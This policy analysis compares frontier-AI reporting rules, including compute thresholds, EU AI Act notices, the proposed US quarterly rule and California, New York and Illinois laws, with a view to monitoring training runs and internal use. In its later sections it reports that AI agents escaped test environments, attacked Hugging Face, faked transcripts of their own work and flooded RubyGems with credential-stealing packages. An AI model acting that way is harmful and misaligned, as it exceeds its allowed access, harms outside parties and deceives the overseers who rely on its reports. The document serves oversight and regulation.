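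How the guidelines treat **modified models** depends on who makes the change. If the original developer continues training, the result counts as the same model and the total keeps growing. Another company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the ledger, a third is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or eleven days on the example cluster. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the limit for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster would reach in under a day. Publishing training totals would therefore spare some smaller companies unexpected legal duties.

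The table sets out where the three sets of rules differ.

| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making synthetic data | Counts unless public | Left out if reusable | Not covered |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Left out if the teacher stays fixed | Not covered |
| Combined models | Add all the training compute | Shared ancestor once, plus each branch | Add all, if trained together afterwards |
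| Tolerance | 30% error | Small items totalling under 20% need no detailed tracking | Approximations totalling under 5% |

The Frontier Model Forum has the strictest tolerance, 5%, and the shortest list of things to count. The tolerance covers simplifications in the arithmetic, such as ignoring minor operations. The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data, which could add 25%. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, which is a reason to be cautious about its omissions, but independent experts and the Commission reached much the same view on recomputation and discarded branches.

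Its brief also recommends that developers report only the best variant of each base model in each fixed period, such as six months. This may help a regulator decide which models to test, but it works poorly for interim reports, which could miss a variant that was deployed and withdrawn without ever being the best.

Erben and colleagues' 20% allowance is generous when a model is close to a threshold. A developer that used 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning could certify that the reinforcement learning was under 20% of the total and report no detailed figure for it. They argue that thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten, so modest errors do little harm. That argument works for deciding which models deserve attention, but a company's legal duties begin at a particular number.

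### Whether the total still indicates capability

Legislators chose training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that the link between compute and capability is weakening. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced better models. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, and Epoch AI gives three reasons why a single compute total doesn't reflect those improvements.

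Some training operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and spent longer on each answer, scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. One estimate puts the extra training at less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

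The article also points to compute that most rules ignore, such as the compute used to train teacher models and reward models. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A model can also become much more useful without further training when a developer connects it to a web browser or a coding environment, or lets it work longer on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not cover the compute used to run finished models.

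In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what precautions a developer needs. Compute is practical as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. In its article, Epoch AI largely agrees, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute.

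The disagreement is therefore about whether a dangerous model could come from a modest amount of compute. Erben and colleagues concede that compute thresholds would no longer work as an early warning if companies stopped training larger base models and relied on low-compute improvements to old ones. They saw no evidence of this in 2025. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has pointed out that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model by its capabilities even when it falls below the threshold. This answer is sound in principle, but the Commission has to learn about such a model by some means other than the compute threshold.

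Researchers are divided over compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some who favour well-designed thresholds, some who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others who would use them only alongside more direct measures. Where to set the thresholds is also unsettled. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

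Interim reports can avoid part of this dispute by giving a subtotal for each stage instead of one sum. The ledger's model would appear as 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, with separate lines for synthetic data, for running teachers and reward models, and for abandoned branches. A regulator could add up whichever lines its law covers, and could recalculate old totals if the law changed. It would also notice if a developer's reinforcement learning compute tripled from one report to the next while the total barely changed.

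## Reporting planned and current training runs

A developer has to reserve chips and electricity well before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will use. An EU rule and a proposed US rule both rely on this. The EU rule has applied since August 2025 and requires a notice for each model that passes or will pass a compute threshold. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly notices in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal before the rule was final.

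### Two weeks' notice in the EU

*Article 52* of the AI Act, as amended up to July 2026, sets out the EU procedure for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.

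If the two-week deadline started only when a run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and not when the developer learned that it would, the notice could come very late. The example cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day of a run and adds another 4.8 × 10²⁵ over the next two weeks. A notice sent on the last permitted day would reach the Commission on day 17, with the model at 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run planned to total 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would already be over.

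The European Commission's guidelines tie the two-week notification deadline to the compute estimate that developers make before pre-training. If the estimate is above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, a later decision can start the two-week period. For example, a company might plan a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and file nothing, then approve another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning a month later. It would then know that the model will pass the threshold, so it would have two weeks from the approval to notify the Commission, even if the extra training had not begun.

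The guidelines require an estimate before the run, but they allow the notice to come after the run has started. A developer that finishes its estimate the evening before launch can file almost two weeks into the run, after about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies also have little reason to write down an estimate early if doing so starts the notice period. It would be safer to count from a dated decision that the company has to make anyway, such as approving the cluster reservation.

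### What the notice contains

In the notice, the Commission asks only for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two significant figures suggest more precision than the Commission requires. It accepts an error of 30%, so a reported 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could represent anything from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

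Under the guidance on notices, developers need not give a start date, a location, a description of the data or a forecast of the model's capabilities, and they need not send updates. Because further training by the same company does not create a new model, a developer that filed at 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no obvious duty to file again at ten times that amount. The Commission can therefore use notices to learn of large models, but not to follow their training.

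It is also unclear how the procedure applies to a model that a company intends to keep in-house, because the duty falls on "providers", which the Act defines partly by whether they place a model on the EU market.

Companies file notices through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also report serious incidents there, so the Commission could in principle match an incident to the notice for the model involved.

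### Contesting the classification, or not filing at all

A provider may argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects evidence about capabilities, such as benchmark results or forecasts of those results based on how similar models have improved with scale. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and the tools it will use. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

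The provider's duties continue after it sends an argument and end only when the Commission tells it that the argument is accepted. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission shows the provider a draft of the decision and lets it respond. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information used to make it proves incomplete or wrong. This duty resembles the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.

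Oddly, the Commission gets the most detail at this stage on models whose developers say they are not at the frontier. A company seeking an exemption sends something close to a full training report, while a company that accepts its classification sends one number and a method.

If a provider doesn't report a model and the Commission finds out about it, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider. The provider's duties date from the moment the model met the condition, so staying silent gains it no grace period. Finding an unreported model is harder than acting on it, and under *Recital 113* of the Act (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website), the Commission relies on the AI Office's monitoring and on alerts from a panel of scientists.

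The Commission's criteria for designating a model below the threshold include test results, the number of users and access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections. The list could help enforcement, since customers and competitors may notice a missing model before officials do.

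### The Commission's power to ask for more

Companies had to send notices from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, its officials relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about risk assessment, which they plan to continue. Amendments in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

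The Commission can now require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office needs reliable facts about a model to judge whether its provider is meeting its obligations.

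The first binding requests went out in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms among the recipients.

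The safety requests covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor models after release. This list comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, published by the certification firm Nemko Digital. Press and law-firm accounts of the requests do not mention any question about future training runs or compute totals.

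On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press and was asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

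A regulator that receives one notice per model could easily end up with separate notices of different ages. It would then have to write to each company to find out which training runs have finished, grown or been abandoned. A regular list of runs would provide this information without a formal request.

### The American plan for quarterly notices

The US proposal would have provided something close to that list. It began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report planned and current training of the most powerful models, as well as any large computing clusters they owned or acquired. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defence.

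The department's Bureau of Industry and Security started with a single mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule published that September, would have turned the survey into a permanent duty. The procedure had four steps:

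1. On 15 January, April, July and October, a company would email the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. The same applied to acquiring a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.
2. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover its training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how it protected both, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
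3. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If the Bureau needed an answer clarified, the company would have seven days.
4. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this every quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row.

The last step, which has no equivalent in the EU procedure, would let the Bureau notice a missing report for nearly two years after a company's last large training run.

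The cluster threshold is based on peak speed, so utilisation does not affect it. The example cluster's peak speed is exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, so one more chip would make it reportable. Since a cluster of this size needs 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would have covered almost any single site able to complete a reportable run within a month. A developer that used a smaller cluster for longer would still have had to report the run.

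However, the proposed rule did not say whether to add together the compute used for a model's pre-training and reinforcement learning. Its threshold applied to "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, and it defined training broadly enough to include both. The EU, by contrast, adds up all the compute used on a model. The model in the previous section's ledger used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. If these count as two runs, neither is reportable under the proposed rule, although the model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

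### How early each regulator would hear of a run

The six-month horizon gives good warning of runs planned well ahead. A company that decided in February to start a run in June would include it in its April notice, at least six weeks before training began. Consecutive notices overlap by three months, so a planned run that has not started by the second notice appears in both, and the Bureau could see whether the plan had changed.

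The Bureau might get no advance warning of a run approved just after a filing date. If the developer approved a run on 16 April and started it on 1 May, the example cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations on 30 May. The Bureau would learn of the run on 15 July, 75 days after it started. Even if the Bureau sent questions that day, the answers might not arrive until 14 August. Under the EU procedure, if the developer had a compute estimate ready on the day of approval, the notice would be due on 30 April, the day before the run started.

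But the EU notice would contain only the compute figure, while by mid-August the Bureau would also know about the security measures and the red-team results. It would be better to combine the two. The company would file a short notice within two weeks of approving the run, then list it in every quarterly or monthly report until the run ended.

### Objections, and the end of the proposal

The Bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024 on how often companies should file, how it should collect and store the information, and where the thresholds should be.

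The burden of quarterly filing is a weak objection, because companies that train above the reporting thresholds can spare the staff time. The Bureau estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each a year, or roughly two weeks' work for one person every quarter.

Storage is a more serious concern. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", but its draft rule had companies send the quarterly notices to an ordinary email address and left the method for submitting the detailed answers to later instructions.

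The legal basis was also open to challenge. The Defense Production Act is meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defence, and the Bureau argued that the armed forces need to know whether models are reliable and secure before suppliers build them into military equipment. That makes sense for a model in an aircraft, but some other information the Bureau wanted was less directly related to military supply, such as the results of tests of whether a model can copy itself. The Bureau justified asking for those results as preparation for misuse by adversaries.

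President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but the power to collect them comes from the Defense Production Act. A later president could order similar reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps that Act in force. The 10²⁶ figure remains in the Illinois act.

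### A training report, field by field

Neither procedure provides a complete form for an individual run. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) comes closest, with eight items that a company could share before training. It starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, in which case they would share the information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

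The table below uses Belfield's fields. The entries describe the ledger's model, with a start date of 1 March and an update on day 14, after the developer discovers that utilisation is 35% instead of 40%.

| Field | Before the run | Update on day 14 | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 March to 1 April | End moves to 6 April | Regulator, auditor and outside testers; public after release |
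| Compute | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP pre-training, 3 × 10²⁵ reinforcement learning | 4.2 × 10²⁵ so far, same planned total | Regulator and auditor; public after release |
| Training data | 3.33 × 10¹³ tokens, any biological sequences, checks for sabotaged data | 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens processed | Regulator and auditor; summary for the public |
| Expected capability | Forecast level and nearest risk threshold | Test results that differ from the forecast | Regulator and auditor; public if the company expects to cross a threshold |
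| Monitoring | Planned tests and the results that would stop the run | Tests completed, any pauses | Regulator and auditor; outline for the public |
| Cluster | Location, owner, power source, peak speed | Chips added or removed | Regulator and auditor; owner and power source for the public |
| Security | Protection of buildings, staff and networks | Breaches and major changes | Regulator and auditor; public learns only whether the company meets its commitments |
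| Evaluators | Names, resources, weeks available | Any changes | Everyone |

Belfield recommends sharing full security details only with trusted actors. He sees little reason to keep the evaluators' names secret, since companies usually publish them after training. For dates, compute, data and capability, he gives arguments on both sides and leaves the decision open. The last column of the table lists a decision for each of these, mainly to delay publication.

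A competitor that knows when a training run will end can guess the model's release date and rush out its own, but this information is much less useful once the model is on sale. So are compute figures, which would help rivals estimate costs and performance. But if companies wait until then to disclose these details, the public loses the warning. Belfield wants schools, universities and job centres to have time to prepare for more capable models. A less detailed early notice could give them most of what they need, for instance that a company expects to finish a run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the spring.

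Data is more contentious. Companies say their datasets give them an advantage over competitors, and some have paid rights-holders for access. Critics allege that secrecy about training data hides copyrighted material taken without permission. A regulator tracking training runs needs to know only the dataset's size and whether it contains anything, such as biological sequences, that might give the model dangerous abilities.

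Keeping the cluster's location secret will probably become less useful over time. Belfield points out that outsiders can already see large sites and their gas turbines in satellite images. But naming the cluster that will train a particular model could help an attacker choose a target, so that detail should be shared only with the regulator and the auditor.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that companies give governments more technical detail about current and upcoming runs, including the model's architecture, how they filtered the data, how they used human feedback and what the training rewarded. An auditor would need these details to explain why a model had learned to behave badly. Companies could keep them ready and supply them on request, since a regulator reading a monthly list of runs generally would not need them.

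### Checking the fields against one another

Belfield's best argument for collecting several fields is that they should be consistent. The planned dates, the size of the cluster and the total compute together imply a utilisation. For the ledger's model,

1.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 32 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 40%,

which is normal for a language model. If the company reported the same total after only 20 days, it would imply 64%, just above the range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give. The regulator should then ask whether the company had used more chips than it declared, or had counted in a lower-precision format with a higher peak speed. If the run took 60 days, utilisation would be 21%. There might be an innocent reason, such as repeated hardware faults, but the same cluster could also have been training a second model that wasn't on the list.

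The regulator can compare the forecast capability with the compute and data in the same way, though less exactly. Belfield suggests that a mismatch should prompt further questions. This method is good at catching mistakes and careless omissions, but it will not catch a company that invents consistent figures, because the company supplies all of them.

Updates make the comparison more useful. In the table, the fall in utilisation explains both the delay to 6 April and the lower running total, so the regulator has no reason to worry. If the end date had moved but the running total had matched the original plan, the company would need to explain why. Each update should therefore keep the original forecast next to the new one. It should also show whether the run is planned, under way, paused, finished or abandoned, so that abandoned runs do not disappear from the list.

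### Keeping the reports confidential

Belfield argues that reporting before a training run adds little work because companies already have the information. This is convincing for dates and compute, though someone still has to check the figures before signing them. The risk of a leak is a better reason for companies to resist early reporting.

Both procedures give the reported information legal protection. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The EU's AI Act also has a confidentiality article. Companies that follow the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* fill in a documentation form for each model, but the AI Office can see an entry only if it requests the entry, states a legal basis and purpose, and strictly needs the information for its work at the time.

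Legal protection would not prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing reported information, and a database of every developer's future runs, cluster locations and security measures would be a more attractive target than any one company's files. The simplest precaution is to collect less. A regulator needs to keep records of each run's dates, compute and status, but its staff could read the security plans at the company's offices. Illinois allows developers to require their auditors to do the same.

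Companies may also hesitate to tell a foreign regulator what they would tell their own government. The Seoul commitments mention home governments, but the EU's procedure also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell models in Europe. A developer could reasonably send the Commission its compute figures and leave the full security file with its home government, provided the Commission can find out whether that government has reviewed it.

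Competition law is less of an obstacle. According to Belfield, sharing commercially sensitive plans with the public or a government should not raise competition concerns, but sharing them privately with selected competitors might. A regulator can therefore collect run schedules from every developer, but it should not pass one company's schedule to another. It could publish combined figures, such as the number of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP that developers expect to start in the next six months. Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier, even a combined figure could reveal one company's plans, so the regulator might sometimes have to give a range.

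## Reporting deployment status and internal use

After a training run ends, the developer can test the model, use it in-house, sell it or set it aside. Laws in California, New York and Illinois and the EU's code of practice call for some reporting at this stage, mostly on risk assessments, releases and incidents. None of them requires a company to file a regular list of the models it has in use.

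### Why status is harder to report than compute

A status report needs a dated history as well as the current status, because a model's deployment status can change and then change back between reports. If a company pauses a model on 5 May and restarts it on 20 May, month-end reports for April and May would not show the pause. Compute reports do not have this problem because a model's training compute can only go up. If a monthly compute report goes missing, the next total will include the missing operations.

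A model can also have several statuses at once. A company's staff might use it freely while forty customers have limited access and a version connected to a web browser is on hold. If access for staff, outside testers, selected customers and the public can each be on, paused or not yet granted, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The label "general release" fits the 27 in which public access is on.

Model names are also a poor guide. A developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or relax a safeguard without renaming it, and can offer different versions under one name. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests from ordinary users but lets a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

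A model's deployment status can change during an incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun. A quarterly report with one status per model would have listed Sol as released and probably left out the internal model.

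### California's duties, step by step

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as Illinois. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out five kinds of reporting:

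1. A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from its own use of its models. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
2. Any frontier developer publishes a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output, and a way to contact the company. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
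3. Every three months, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.
4. A frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
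5. From 1 January 2027, the office sends the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

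The transparency report comes closest to a status report, but it covers only one change of status. As in Illinois, "deploy" means making a model available to third parties, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers without publishing a report. It also doesn't have to publish one when it pauses or withdraws a model, or when it opens an unchanged model to the public after a limited release.

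An incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Few incidents will qualify. Two of the four categories, loss of control and theft of or tampering with model weights, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

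Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar, and the Hugging Face attack probably falls below it. The attack caused no physical damage, but some of the agents faked the transcripts of their own work, which might put the attack in the fourth category. OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

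In July 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as requiring companies to publish risk assessments of the models they deploy internally, which no major developer was doing. The final law replaced publication with a confidential summary. As with the Illinois summaries, this protects sensitive details, but nobody outside the state government can tell if a summary leaves something out.

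### What the internal-use summaries leave out

SB 53 requires companies to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not specify how many assessments a company must make, or require the summary to name the models, state when staff began using them or describe what the models can do without approval. Suppose a company uses six frontier models in-house and has formally assessed two. It can send a truthful summary of those two without disclosing that the other four exist.

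LawAI also concludes, in a separate set of proposed amendments, that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The published framework partly guards against this. Under SB 53, it must describe how the company assesses and mitigates risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Officials can compare the summary with these promises, but they still need to know which models the promises apply to.

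In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also treats some early decisions as unusually important, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming incident reports. (One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

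A list of models in use would help officials check claims, because they can't verify a claim about a model they don't know exists. It would also help them prioritize incident reports. A report that an agent has escaped from a test environment is more urgent if the same model already has access to customers' computers.

LawAI's more specific amendments would replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports that cover internal deployment, programmes that give selected outsiders access, and the use of AI to automate AI research. A company would have to disclose any finding that a model has reached, or will probably reach, a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, the company would have 24 hours to send an update. The company would have to report on each category of risk whether or not it had planned an assessment,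 which would remove the incentive to assess less.

LawAI would also apply the incident rules to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example cluster needs 29 days to reach that level, so an escape on day 20 would not be reportable. It is not publicly known whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was above the threshold.

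The state has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two agencies to recommend changes to the law, including wider incident reporting that would cover a range of loss-of-control incidents. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). To use that authority, an official would need a current list of where the model is running and under what names.

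### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follow California's law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. California's law focuses on transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds a yearly independent audit. All three require incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

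The clearest difference between New York's and California's laws is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The Carnegie Endowment noted this difference when both laws were still bills. A shorter deadline will produce less complete reports, which is acceptable if the company then has to send updates.

According to KPMG, the reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's Department of Financial Services and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Illinois act in consultation with the attorney general. A financial regulator is used to regular company filings, while emergency agencies are more used to urgent calls. LawAI notes that SB 53 lets California share incident reports with the federal government and some state bodies, but does not authorise it to share the internal-use summaries. The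 three agencies could therefore each hold a summary from the same company, received on different schedules, without being able to compare them.

Supporters of these laws would resist making them much more prescriptive. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, John Bailey considers required transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing safety methods into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a list of models and dates, which would remain useful whatever methods the companies adopted.

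### The EU's Model Report and incident deadlines

Companies that follow the EU code of practice send the AI Office a Model Report before they release a model that poses systemic risk. According to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, what outside evaluators did and any material changes in the risks. The company has to update the report as the risks change. It must also finalise its general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch.

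The company widens its risk assessment, or repeats it in full, if monitoring after release, an incident or a light test at a trigger point raises concern. It must also repeat the full assessment if the conditions that made the risk acceptable will no longer hold, or if the way the model is built into other systems has changed, or is about to change, substantially.

This last condition covers changes that don't show up in a compute count. Suppose a company connects a released model to a tool that can make payments. The model's training compute stays the same, and in California the company might decide that the model itself is not "substantially modified". The code, however, requires a new assessment whenever the way the model is used within a system changes substantially.

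The code's shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days, for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Companies must keep the reports for at least five years. For most cyberattacks, however, it is hard to tell whether the duty to report applies. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for complete AI systems before they added rules for general-purpose models, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects.

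The Commission has tried to fill the gap with its guidelines and the code, neither of which is binding. Both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and LawAI argues that this should include attacks by the model as well as attacks on it.

Because it is unclear how the Act applies to in-house models, companies may also fail to report incidents involving them. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but LawAI thinks the duty to report probably arose more naturally from the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol than from that of the internal model. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI might have concluded that it did not have to report the attack. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal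 users' credentials.

### When a model helps to build the next one

Using a model to develop its successor is one kind of internal use that has attracted particular attention. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they do this. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the plan would give the federal government more information about the role of AI in developing new models, while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's dealings with developers.

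People who disagree about whether to slow AI development support the idea. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides. They still want the government and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research, and they think any measure adopted now should have few downsides even if full automation proves unlikely. California's November recommendations also call for transparency about this automation and propose a power to cap it.

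Enforcing a limit on this use would require knowing when the use began. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a legislative outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. The outline includes risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop more advanced ones. If the wait started on 1 April, it would end between 31 May and 30 June. A quarterly report with 15 days for filing would arrive on 15 July, after even the longest wait had ended. The company would have to report the start of the wait within days for anyone to check its compliance during the wait.

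It is also unclear what a company should disclose. A company can easily report the share of code that a model writes, but that figure is hard to interpret because a thousand lines of routine tests may matter less than one decision about what to train next. Permissions are easier to check because an auditor can later compare the company's answers with the access logs. The company can say whether a model may start a training run, choose which experiments to fund, grade another model's safety tests or change training code without a person's approval.

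### OpenAI from July to September 2026

OpenAI's changes over one quarter show what a status report would have to record. The company later described many of them in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026). The last column below shows what a regulator would have learned from a plain list of models and training runs as of 30 September.

| Date | Change | On a list dated 30 September |
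|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol goes on general release | Released |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and moves to contain them | Nothing |
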